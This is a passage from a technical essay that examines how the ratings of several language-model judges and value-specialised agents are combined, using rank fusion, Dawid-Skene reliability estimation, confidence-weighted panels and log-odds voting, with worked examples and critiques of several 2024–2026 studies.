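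Wu and colleagues' own illustration, with three figure-skating judges and eight skaters, shows how much this can matter. Two judges give the eighth skater a perfect 10, while the third gives 7.0 after giving everyone else at least 9.4. The paper treats the 7.0 as manipulation. Applying the rules to these marks gives:

| Rule | Third judge's weight | Eighth skater's place |
|---|---|---|
| Average of raw marks | 33% | 8th |
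| Average of rescaled marks | 33% | 2nd |
| Rescaled marks, weighted by diversity strength | 47% | 7th |
| Average rank | 33% | 2nd |
| Rank, weighted by 1/diversity strength | 22% | 1st |

Rescaling moves the skater up from last place to second. Diversity weighting then undoes almost all of that improvement because it gives the suspect judge nearly half the weight.

If the eighth skater withdraws, the first and third judges' rescaled curves become identical, even though the third judge ranks the first judge's favourite sixth of seven. The second judge, who gave nobody a 9.8, now has the only different curve and gets half the weight in the score rule.

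The system also uses diversity strength to decide which combinations to keep. Five lists can form 26 groups of two or more, and applying four rules to each group gives 104 combined lists. The system keeps the five with the highest diversity strength and repeats the process on them. It stops when the highest value falls below 0.05 or when it reaches six layers, then averages the ranks of the last five lists. Of 11,375 test questions, the process stopped at the first layer for 1,552 and at the second for 5,457.

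This procedure can drop a value entirely. For example, the system could keep five lists that all leave out sanctity, because each value is missing from 11 of the 26 groups. The designer never states how much any value should count, so the balance among the values on a given question depends largely on the shapes of the curves.

### The costs of ranking

Plain average ranks avoid the problem of spread, but they lose information that a designer may want. The third skating judge might have seen a dangerous illegal move that the other two missed. The marks would look exactly the same, and average rank would treat the 7.0 as if it were 9.3, one place below the judge's next-lowest mark. Likewise, a harmlessness specialist that ranks a reply last has the same effect whether the reply is slightly tactless or explains how to make poisonous gas. (Whether a strong preference deserves more influence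 is a separate question.)

Ranks also magnify trivial differences. If the sanctity probabilities for 91 pairs all lie between 0.020 and 0.022, their ranks still run from 1 to 91, and sanctity counts as much as a value that matters a great deal in those pairs. Many tied scores from one model can also weaken a combination of ranks, as Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*. Their decision tree gave many items the same score when predicting which of two faces a viewer preferred.

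Another drawback is that the winner can depend on candidates that have no chance of winning. Voting theorists call average rank the Borda count, and *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) illustrates this weakness with five voters who split three to two between two options. Suppose the care and loyalty scorers rank "talk to the friend first" above "report the friend", while the fairness, authority and sanctity scorers rank them the other way. Reporting wins, with an average rank of 1.4 against 1.6. If we add "send the friend a message first", which every scorer ranks just below talking, then talking wins, with an average rank of 1.6 against 1.8 for reporting.

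| Reply | Care and loyalty | Fairness, authority and sanctity | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the friend first | 1 | 2 | **1.6** |
| Send the friend a message first | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Report the friend | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |

Talking now wins, although no scorer rates talking against reporting any differently than before. The near-duplicate moved reporting down one place in the care and loyalty rankings but left talking's place unchanged in the other three.

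Wu and colleagues' pipeline produces many near-duplicate claims. The care, fairness and sanctity agents, for example, all made some version of the claim that pollution would increase. Each of the 14 recycling claims appears in 13 pairs, so if GPT-4.1-nano had turned one sentence into two claims instead of one, it would have added 14 more pairs and might have changed the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that generated text naturally contains near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses the Borda count's sensitivity to duplicates to prove that a standard way of training reward models from comparisons has the same weakness.

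Some voting rules, including instant-runoff voting, ignore exact duplicates of a candidate. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more candidates, near-duplicates can still change the winner under each of the three such rules it studies. But in real rankings from Scottish elections, small juries and skating judges, the more similar two candidates were, the less likely removing one was to change the winner, especially under those rules. These rules would be a reasonable replacement for average rank here, though like average rank they ignore how strong an objection is.

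A plain average of raw scores doesn't have this problem, because adding a candidate can't change the order of the others. Rescaling and diversity weighting reintroduce it, because both depend on the full set of candidates.

### Similarity to human-revised answers

Wu and colleagues used BERTScore to compare the replies with the crowd workers' revised answers. BERTScore matches each word in a reply to the most similar word in the revised answer and averages the similarities.

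| Method | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Best single agent (loyalty) | 0.8663 |
| Five agents debating for two rounds | 0.8698 |
| Random pair of claims, rewritten as a reply | 0.8827 |
| Fusion with one layer | 0.9007 |
| Fusion with several layers | 0.9098 |

The fusion selects better pairs than chance, but more than a third of its lead over the best agent comes from replying with two short claims, even random ones. This is probably because the revised answers are also short. For example, the reference for the recycling question has only two sentences, one about pollution and one about conserving the environment.

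*Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system, which used single claims and one layer, and reports the four rules separately. Average score reached 0.8831 and average rank 0.8847, and diversity weighting raised these only to 0.8832 and 0.8849. These small differences don't show that the weights are harmless, because the researchers compared the choices of all 26 groups with the revised answer and kept the best for each rule, which would hide many of the cases where a rule chose badly. Although the rank rules did slightly better here, a score rule gave the best result on all four datasets in Xu and colleagues' tests, where the task was to predict a yes-or-no label.

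BERTScore is a blunt measure of moral content. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced it, notes that scores fall in a narrow range, so a difference of 0.01 can matter, but 0.91 doesn't mean that a reply is 91% right. When Ziems and colleagues tested models that write moral rules, a rule picked at random from the training data scored 0.896. *FinNuE* (2025) compared sentences that differed only in a financial figure. A pair whose figures were 36 percentage points apart scored 0.976, while a pair only 0.44 points apart scored lower, at 0.964. A measure that misses such a gap could easily miss the difference between "you should report him" and "you shouldn't".

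Even a perfect measure of similarity would not test the tradeoff between values, because each reference is one worker's revised answer, which had to be neutral or fit that worker's single rule. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says it smokes marijuana to relax. One rule for this exchange is that using harmful substances is bad, and another is that trying recreational drugs is okay. A reply that matches the revised answer for one rule may contradict the answer for the other. Nobody asked the workers how to balance five values, so a score of 0.9098 can't show that the system balanced them as anyone intended. The workers were also mostly liberal, with conservative-leaning workers writing 22% of the annotations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't capture all aspects of value alignment and that human evaluation is essential.

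The second experiment had a clearer target. It fused five classifiers that predicted whether most people would call an action clearly wrong, and accuracy rose from 89.7% for the best classifier to 92.2%. Because all five predicted the same label, the result supports fusion as a way to reduce errors but isn't evidence about how to trade one value against another.

### A moral profile as an input

Wu and colleagues built on a system that does let users state their priorities. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) also tuned five moral agents, but they trained another language model to combine the answers. That model reads the question, the five answers and a *moral profile*, a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value, and writes one reply.

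The combining model learned to use the profile's numbers by imitating the revised answers in the Moral Integrity Corpus. No formula links the profile to the reply, so doubling the number for care doesn't necessarily double care's influence, or change the reply at all. The model also reads the agents' full answers, so an agent that writes more forcefully might influence the reply more than its number warrants.

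Dognin and colleagues report that their system's replies shared more wording with the revised answers than the comparison models' replies did. They didn't test the profile. A simple test would have been to keep the question and the five answers fixed, raise one number in the profile, and see whether the reply moved towards the moral value it represents.

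## Moral ratings weighted by each model's estimated reliability

A designer can also weight each model by its reliability, estimated from how well its ratings fit the others'. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, with 42,501 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

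GPT-4o-mini shortened each post to at most 150 tokens. Several general language models then rated the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five moral theories: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (the greatest total benefit) and commonsense morality. The method merges the models' ratings under each theory separately and never weighs one theory against another. It infers how much influence each model has, rather than using stated weights.

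### Estimating verdicts and reliability together

The method descends from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which examined errors in patient records. Dawid and Skene knew neither the patients' true responses, which would have let them count each observer's errors, nor the error rates, which would have shown them how much to trust each observer. They therefore guessed one, used it to estimate the other, and repeated. This procedure is called *expectation maximisation*.

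Yuan and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Assume that each dilemma has a hidden yes-or-no label under each theory, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
2. Describe each model by two bell curves. One covers the ratings it gives when the hidden label is "acceptable", with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. The other covers "unacceptable", with μ₀ and σ₀. Both are *truncated* normal distributions, cut off at 0 and 1 and rescaled so that the probabilities still sum to one.
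3. Start every model with means of 0.8 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.1.
4. For each dilemma and theory, multiply together the densities that the models' "acceptable" curves give to their ratings, and do the same for the "unacceptable" curves. The first product divided by the sum of both is γ, the probability that the label is "acceptable". (The two labels are equally likely beforehand.)
5. Re-estimate each model's μ₁ and σ₁ from all its ratings, counting each rating in proportion to γ, and its μ₀ and σ₀ in proportion to 1 − γ.
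6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the numbers settle.

The collective verdict is "acceptable" if the final γ is above 0.5. Each model has only one set of four numbers for all five theories, so a model that does badly on deontology also loses influence on justice.

### What one rating is worth

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the products in step 4 into a sum:

log(γ ÷ (1 − γ)) = sum over models of log(f₁(a) ÷ f₀(a))

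where a is a model's rating and f₁ and f₀ are its two curves. Each term is that model's vote, positive for "acceptable" and negative for "unacceptable". If the two curves have the same variance σ² and their means are equally far from 0.5, the cut-offs at 0 and 1 affect both curves equally and cancel out, which leaves

vote = [(a − μ₀)² − (a − μ₁)²] ÷ 2σ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)(a − 0.5) ÷ σ²

Suppose a decisive model has means of 0.95 and 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If it rates a dilemma 0.9, its vote is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.01 = 36. A hedging model has means of 0.65 and 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If it rates the same dilemma 0.35, its vote is 0.3 × (−0.15) ÷ 0.0225 = −2. Eighteen such hedging models would balance the decisive one. In a plain average of the ratings, three would outvote it.

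In Dawid and Skene's method, an observer reports only a category. An observer who is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question has a vote with a weight of log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2, however sure they feel. Replacing categories with continuous ratings lets confidence affect the vote.

Yuan and colleagues state that models with small variances and means near 1 and 0 have a stronger influence, which they take to reflect higher reliability. That is true if everything else is equal, but a model can have a strong influence without extreme means. If the decisive model moved all its ratings towards 0.5, to one ninth of their former distance, its means would be 0.55 and 0.45. Its vote would still be 36, because the smaller variance makes up for the smaller distances. So the method corrects for a model that keeps all its ratings too close to 0.5, as Wang and colleagues' fitted exponents did,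 and it does so without an answer key. A model's influence depends on the gap between its two means divided by its standard deviation, which is 9 for the decisive model and 2 for the hedger.

### The estimated reliabilities

The table gives the estimates for Yuan and colleagues' first group of models. The last two columns show the results of the full formula, with unequal variances and truncation, for each model's average rating of an acceptable case and its average rating of an unacceptable one.

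| Model | μ₁ (σ₁) | μ₀ (σ₀) | Vote at μ₁ | Vote at μ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.658 (0.129) | 0.418 (0.140) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 (0.147) | 0.274 (0.159) | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 (0.143) | 0.373 (0.127) | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.529 (0.158) | 0.401 (0.135) | 0.3 | −0.5 |

All four models give hedged ratings, and the strongest has roughly three to five times the vote of the weakest, which is less lopsided than the eighteen-to-one example. These models are old, and newer ones may give more decisive ratings.

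The method also corrects for leniency. GPT-3.5 is a harsh rater, so its rating of 0.45 counts as a vote of about 0.4 for "acceptable". The same rating from GPT-4o-mini, a generous rater, counts as a vote of about 1.2 against.

The collective probability γ is much more extreme than the ratings it combines. If each of the four models gives its average rating for acceptable cases, the ratings average 0.58, but the votes add up to about 4.4, which makes γ about 0.99. This means γ shouldn't be read as a degree of acceptability.

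To test robustness, Yuan and colleagues added an artificial rater that gave 0 or 1 at random. They measured each model's agreement with the collective verdict by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the proportion of the group's "acceptable" verdicts that the model also gave with the proportion of the model's "acceptable" verdicts that the group also gave. When they averaged the ratings, the random rater agreed with the result better than any real model did, scoring between 72 and 81 on the five theories, because its extreme ratings outweighed the others' cautious ones. Under expectation maximisation it scored between 42 and 56, and the real models' scores changed by less than 0.1.

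This is good evidence that the method can discount confidence that is pure noise. But the result may depend on the starting point. A rater that gives only 0 or 1 would fit perfectly if its own ratings were the hidden labels, and no other solution fits better by the method's criterion. With the starting values in step 3, a random rating of 1 has an initial vote of 30, while the four real models' average ratings of an acceptable case add up to only about 18. The published run didn't follow the random rater, but the labels might still come to match the ratings of, say, a rater that always sided with narrators who apologise, so a developer would be wise to try several starting points.

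### Retuning the dissenters

Yuan and colleagues then tried to bring outlying models' ratings closer to the group's. Llama-2-13B's ratings agreed least with the group's on deontology and utilitarianism. The team copied the tokens that spell each theory's name and trained only the numbers representing those copies, plus a small added output layer, to reproduce γ. A penalty kept the new tokens close to their original meanings. Llama then rated the dilemmas again using the new tokens.

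In the published scores, a rating of exactly 0.5 counts as "unacceptable". An appendix repeats the main comparisons with 0.5 counted as "acceptable", and the last column shows those results.

| Group and retuned model | Theory | F1 before and after | F1 if 0.5 counts as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, Llama-2-13B | Deontology | 37.7 → 59.0 | 56.6 → 68.1 |
| Four models, Llama-2-13B | Utilitarianism | 41.6 → 49.8 | 65.6 → 68.5 |
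| With Moonshot as a fifth model, Llama-2-13B | Deontology | 38.8 → 44.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 |
| With Moonshot as a fifth model, Llama-2-13B | Utilitarianism | 40.8 → 46.7 | 65.3 → 67.6 |
| Four Llama models, Llama-2-7B | Deontology | 39.8 → 37.9 | – |
| Four Llama models, Llama-2-7B | Utilitarianism | 43.1 → 39.1 | – |

Yuan and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the collective verdicts contain coherent moral knowledge. They attribute the failure in the last group to a lack of real consensus among the Llama models, and say that their method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists".

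A network can learn any regular pattern, including a biased one, so successful retuning shows only that the verdicts are predictable. The method also gave the Llama group a verdict on every dilemma, even though the group's consensus was weak. The weakness was visible in the models' estimated reliabilities, their low F1 scores before retuning, and the failure of the retuning.

The last column suggests that much of Llama-2-13B's apparent disagreement came from neutral ratings of 0.5. In the four-model group, counting 0.5 as "acceptable" raised its utilitarianism score by 24 points before any retuning, almost three times the gain from retuning. Across all five theories, retuning slightly raised its average rating for both acceptable cases (from 0.529 to 0.552) and unacceptable ones (from 0.401 to 0.420). Part of its higher score after retuning may come from ratings that moved from 0.5 to just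 above it.

### Hedging because a case is hard

The method corrects for a model that hedges equally on every dilemma, but not for one that hedges only on difficult dilemmas. Suppose two models always agree with the hidden label. The blunt model rates every case around 0.9 or 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The careful model does the same on easy cases, but rates the hard half around 0.6 or 0.4. Its mean ratings are then 0.75 and 0.25, and its variance is ten times the blunt model's. On a case that both rate 0.9, the blunt model's vote is 128 and the careful model's is 8, so hedging on hard cases also greatly reduces the careful model's influence on easy ones.

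This penalty is harder to defend because the models were asked to estimate how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral. If 55% of people would see it as moral, 0.55 is the correct rating, but the method treats it as weak evidence about a hidden yes-or-no answer.

People often disagree about such dilemmas, and models often miss this disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human commenters on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum. The models matched people well where people agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from a panel of models was off by about 0.3 on average, and even the best models often gave one dominant verdict, usually "acceptable". Compared with these models, one that reported the split accurately would look unreliable.

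One partial remedy is to also estimate each case's difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes *GLAD*, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty. An error on a hard item is then weaker evidence that the annotator is unreliable. A version for continuous ratings could treat ratings near 0.5 as normal on hard cases instead of counting them as noise.

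### Models that certify one another

A majority with a shared bias can also make the dissenters look unreliable. Suppose five models begin with the starting values in step 3 and agree on everything except broken promises, which three of them consider unacceptable whatever the excuse. In those cases, the three give 0.2 and the other two give 0.8. Each vote has size 18, so "unacceptable" wins by 54 to 36.

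The method then re-estimates the two dissenters using these labels. If broken promises make up a quarter of the cases labelled unacceptable, the dissenters' mean rating for cases with that label rises from 0.2 to 0.35, and the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to about 0.28. Each dissenter's vote on broken promises falls from 18 to about 2, while each majority vote stays at 18. The margin grows from 18 to about 50 without any new evidence about promises.

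The method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. Language models don't satisfy it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

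*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) corrects for such correlation by dividing the weight of each of N equally good experts by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. If three models' ratings were correlated at 0.56, a method that assumed independence would give them about 2.1 times the combined vote they should have. If the hedgers' ratings were correlated at just 0.2, the correction would keep their combined vote from ever exceeding 10, however many of them there were, and the decisive model would always win.

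Weighting judges by reliability estimated from their agreement can be less accurate than weighting them equally. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On one dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another, it did slightly better, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%. *CARE* (2026) tries to model hidden factors that sway all the judges, such as a preference for long answers. But if every judge has the same moral bias, the ratings alone can't distinguish that bias from the right verdict. *AGORA* (2026), which weights judges' quality scores by estimated reliability, acknowledges the same limit.

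### A shared reference instead of moral truth

Yuan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers and that people facing them often want "reference, not truth", so the method aims for coherence rather than correctness.

Anthropologists have a well-developed version of this idea. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, estimate how well people know their own culture from how much they agree with one another, without an answer key. They cite a study in which Aguaruna informants identified manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when asked again, which suggests that agreement reflected knowledge. Agreement with the group is a reasonable measure of competence if the aim is to describe what the group believes.

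But Romney and colleagues say their model applies only when there is a common set of answers, responses are independent and questions are equally difficult. Moral dilemmas differ greatly in difficulty, the value-specialized models' errors are probably correlated, and there may be no common answer. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model for continuous ratings that allows several consensuses, which would at least let a minority view be treated as a distinct view instead of as noise.

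The consensus among models can also differ from the consensus among people. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the anthropologists' theory to ten language models and to people in ten countries. On questions about science and technology, the models agreed among themselves more than people did, but their consensus answers matched the human ones on fewer than half of the questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the reasons behind moral judgments. When people and models chose the principles that made an action wrong, the overlap in their choices was 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

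Yuan and colleagues found only modest agreement between the collective verdict and human judgment. On 400 human-rated samples, the two matched 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. On the cases that people found clearest, they matched 68% and 78% of the time.

The reply fairly answers the charge that the method claims moral truth, but it doesn't justify giving careful models less influence, since a reference that hides real disagreement is less useful to someone with a hard decision. The reply also fits poorly with the retuning. Yuan and colleagues distinguish a model that holds a plausible alternative view from one that performs poorly because it misunderstood a concept, but the method treats both the same way, as ratings that don't fit the group's labels. Retuning a model towards those labels assumes that it misunderstood the concept.

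Outside evidence could help separate the two. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. Since the prompt asked how the public would judge, a survey could supply such examples, and a model that gave 0.55 when 55% of people approved would then gain influence for being accurate.

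## Judges whose votes are multiplied by their confidence

A designer can ask a judge how sure it is of each verdict and weight its vote by that confidence, instead of estimating its reliability from past ratings. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use such a rule in *From Evidence to Judgment* to grade systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, which may be outdated or contradict one another. Their *judge panel*, a group of language models that evaluate the same output, has three members with fixed priority weights: Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 6, Mistral Small 4 has 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B has 2.

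The panel votes on two yes-or-no questions about each reply. One is whether the reply dealt with the documents properly, for example by presenting both sides of a disputed question or correcting a false claim. The other is whether the reply gives the reference answer as its own conclusion. Each judge states a confidence between 0 and 1 with its vote, and the vote's weight is the judge's priority multiplied by that confidence. The side with the larger total wins, and a tie counts as "no".

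Suppose the first judge votes one way and the other two vote the other way:

| First judge's confidence | Confidence of each of the other two | Totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.40 to 4.50 | first judge |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.80 to 4.75 | first judge |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 4.80 to 4.95 | the other two |

When all three judges are equally confident, the first always wins, because 6 is more than 3 + 2. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would give the same verdicts. The other two can outvote the first only if its confidence is below five sixths of their weighted average confidence, so a first judge whose confidence is always at least 0.84 always wins.

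Confidence can also affect the score when the verdict stays the same. If the panel decides that a reply doesn't give the reference answer, the reply still gets half credit when the "yes" side has at least 30% of the total. If only Mistral votes "yes" and all confidences are equal, "yes" has 27% of the total and the reply gets nothing. If Mistral states a confidence of 1.0 and the others state 0.85, "yes" has 31% and the reply gets half credit.

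Weighting votes by confidence is appealing because it shifts influence from judges that are unsure to judges that are confident. Fixed weights give a judge the same influence whether it finds a question obvious or is guessing. The rule also takes almost no extra work, since the judges only have to add a number to their verdicts.

Mishra and colleagues use the same priorities, without multiplying them by confidence, for a third task: deciding which documents support a claim. A document counts as support only if at least two judges name it and those judges hold more than half the total priority. This gives the first judge a veto, but one other judge must agree before a document counts. The three judges therefore have quite different powers in two parts of the same evaluation, even though their priorities are the same.

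### The best weight for a vote

For a factual question, the best weights are known. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that a judge who is right with probability p should have a vote of

weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

which is the log-odds of being right. The result assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, that each judge is equally reliable whichever answer is true, and that the judges err independently. As in the cropland calculation, independent evidence multiplies, so the log-odds add, and the side with the larger sum is the more probable one.

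Suppose three judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first judge should always decide, and the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right only 79% of the time.

Priorities of 6, 3 and 2 would be the right weights for judges who are right about 90%, 75% and 68% of the time. Mishra and colleagues compared their judges with human reviewers on whether replies had dealt with the documents properly. The judges agreed with the reviewers 74.3%, 64.3% and 73.5% of the time, in order of priority. If agreement stands in for being right, the log-odds are 1.06, 0.59 and 1.02, and any two judges should outvote the third. The whole panel agreed with the reviewers 74.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the first judge alone, which is what one would expect if the first judge decided nearly every case. (The judges' errors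 are probably correlated, so these log-odds are only a rough guide.)

The theory also covers confidence that changes from question to question. If a judge's stated confidence is calibrated, it can replace p in the formula. Multiplying by confidence gives quite different votes:

| Stated confidence | Vote when multiplied by confidence | Vote by log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
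| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

A judge with a confidence of 0.50 is only guessing, but multiplication still gives it half a vote. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 increases a judge's vote by only 24%, while the log-odds more than triple. So if the confidences are right, multiplication wastes much of the information in them.

Multiplying votes by confidence may work better than the log-odds rule when the stated confidences are wrong. Take three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. If each states a confidence of 0.70, the log-odds rule amounts to a majority vote and is right 78% of the time. Now suppose one judge states 0.99 on every question. Its log-odds vote of 4.60 outweighs the other two's combined 1.69, so it decides every answer and the group's accuracy falls to 70%. Outvoting it would take at least six judges who state 0.70 and all disagree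 with it. Under multiplication, the overconfident judge has a weight of 0.99 against 1.40 for the other two, so the majority still wins and the group stays at 78%.

Log-odds voting is therefore the better rule for judges who know how reliable they are, and multiplication is safer for judges who don't.

### How well judges know when they are right

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of replies in which one is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: the number from 0 to 100 that the judge stated, the share of its ten verdicts that matched the most common one, and the probability of the verdict, read directly from the model. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for some of the judges, along with their accuracy in the stated-confidence test.

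| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Error: stated confidence | Error: ten verdicts | Error: model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

No way of measuring confidence was best for every judge. The weaker judges were generally more overconfident, so weighting votes by confidence would give too much influence to the judges least likely to be right. Mistral-Nemo's confidence was within 10 points of either end of the scale on 89% of pairs, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something systematic must have gone wrong, and its calibration errors may be a poor guide to its confidence on other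 tasks. Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

Tian and colleagues also combined the judges' verdicts. A majority vote was right on 80.0% of pairs, whether or not the votes were multiplied by confidence. Most of the judges probably stated similar, high confidences, so the weighting could overturn only a close result. A rule that also weighted judges by inverse entropy was right on six more pairs (81.7%). When Qwen3-235B read all the judges' verdicts and explanations and then decided, accuracy was 86.3%, but with GPT-4o in that role it was 49.7%. The judges' reasons seem to have been more useful than their confidence, at least to Qwen3-235B.

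A judge's internal activity can be a better guide to whether its verdict is right than the confidence it states. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate the chance that a verdict is right from the numbers inside the model at the last word of its output. They fitted the probes on PPE Correctness, where one reply is objectively correct, and PPE Preference, where the label is the reply that people preferred. They then tested the probes on two datasets not used in training, JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

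| Judge and measure | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, stated | 13.1 | 12.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 70B, probe | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, stated | 10.8 | 19.4 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 2.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| J1 Llama 8B, stated | 21.3 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 0.7 |
| J1 Llama 8B, probe | 6.9 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 19.0 |

J1 Llama 8B, a small model tuned for judging, is almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench but off by 26 points on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the good results on RewardBench to the benchmark being easy, since a judge that is always very confident looks calibrated when it is nearly always right. The probes, in contrast, are too cautious on easy questions.

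Judges tend to agree on easy questions, so weighting their votes makes little difference there. The weights matter most on hard questions, where the panel is more likely to split and the weights decide the result, but stated confidence is least reliable on those questions.

### Recalibration on a new task

A designer could correct the judges' confidences before the vote, as Kumar and colleagues did for their classifiers. Fitting the correction requires questions with known answers, which the panel's real task may not have. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and programming.

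They compared two main corrections. One divides the log-odds of the judge's score by a temperature. The other, *Platt scaling*, also adds a constant:

corrected log-odds = a × (log-odds of the score) + b

The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gave 0.5 would score 0.25. The eight main judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.414 before any correction. The table covers 448 transfers from one task to another.

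| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its constant b carries over how often answers were right on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, a, which multiplies the judge's score, was below 0.01, so the correction gave nearly the same probability whatever the score. A single temperature can only move probabilities towards or away from 0.5, so it can go wrong in fewer ways.

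Even the best correction brought the average score only to 0.243, barely better than always giving 0.5. For these small judges, recalibration mostly removed false confidence and left little well-founded confidence. Most of their votes would shrink towards zero in a log-odds vote.

A correction borrowed from another task is riskier for stronger judges. With four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, borrowed Platt scaling worsened the score in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232 before any correction. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. The Claude result covers only one judge, and individual results are noisy with 24 test questions per task, but the advantage of labels from the new task held across all the groups.

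Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing a judge's accuracy on two tasks can't, in general, reveal a bad transfer. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and is perfectly calibrated. On a second task it gives the same scores, but the answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but on the second the judge is more confident in the answers that are less likely to be right. Afrin and Shihab also derived a formal test that uses the accuracy gap to reject bad corrections. In simulations with 1,024 labelled answers from each task, the test caught only 13% of them, and using sixteen labels to fit a temperature does more good.

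### Judges who see one another's confidence

So far each judge has voted without seeing the others' answers. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually before a final vote. If they also see one another's confidence, a confident model can gain influence twice, first by persuading the others and then through its own vote.

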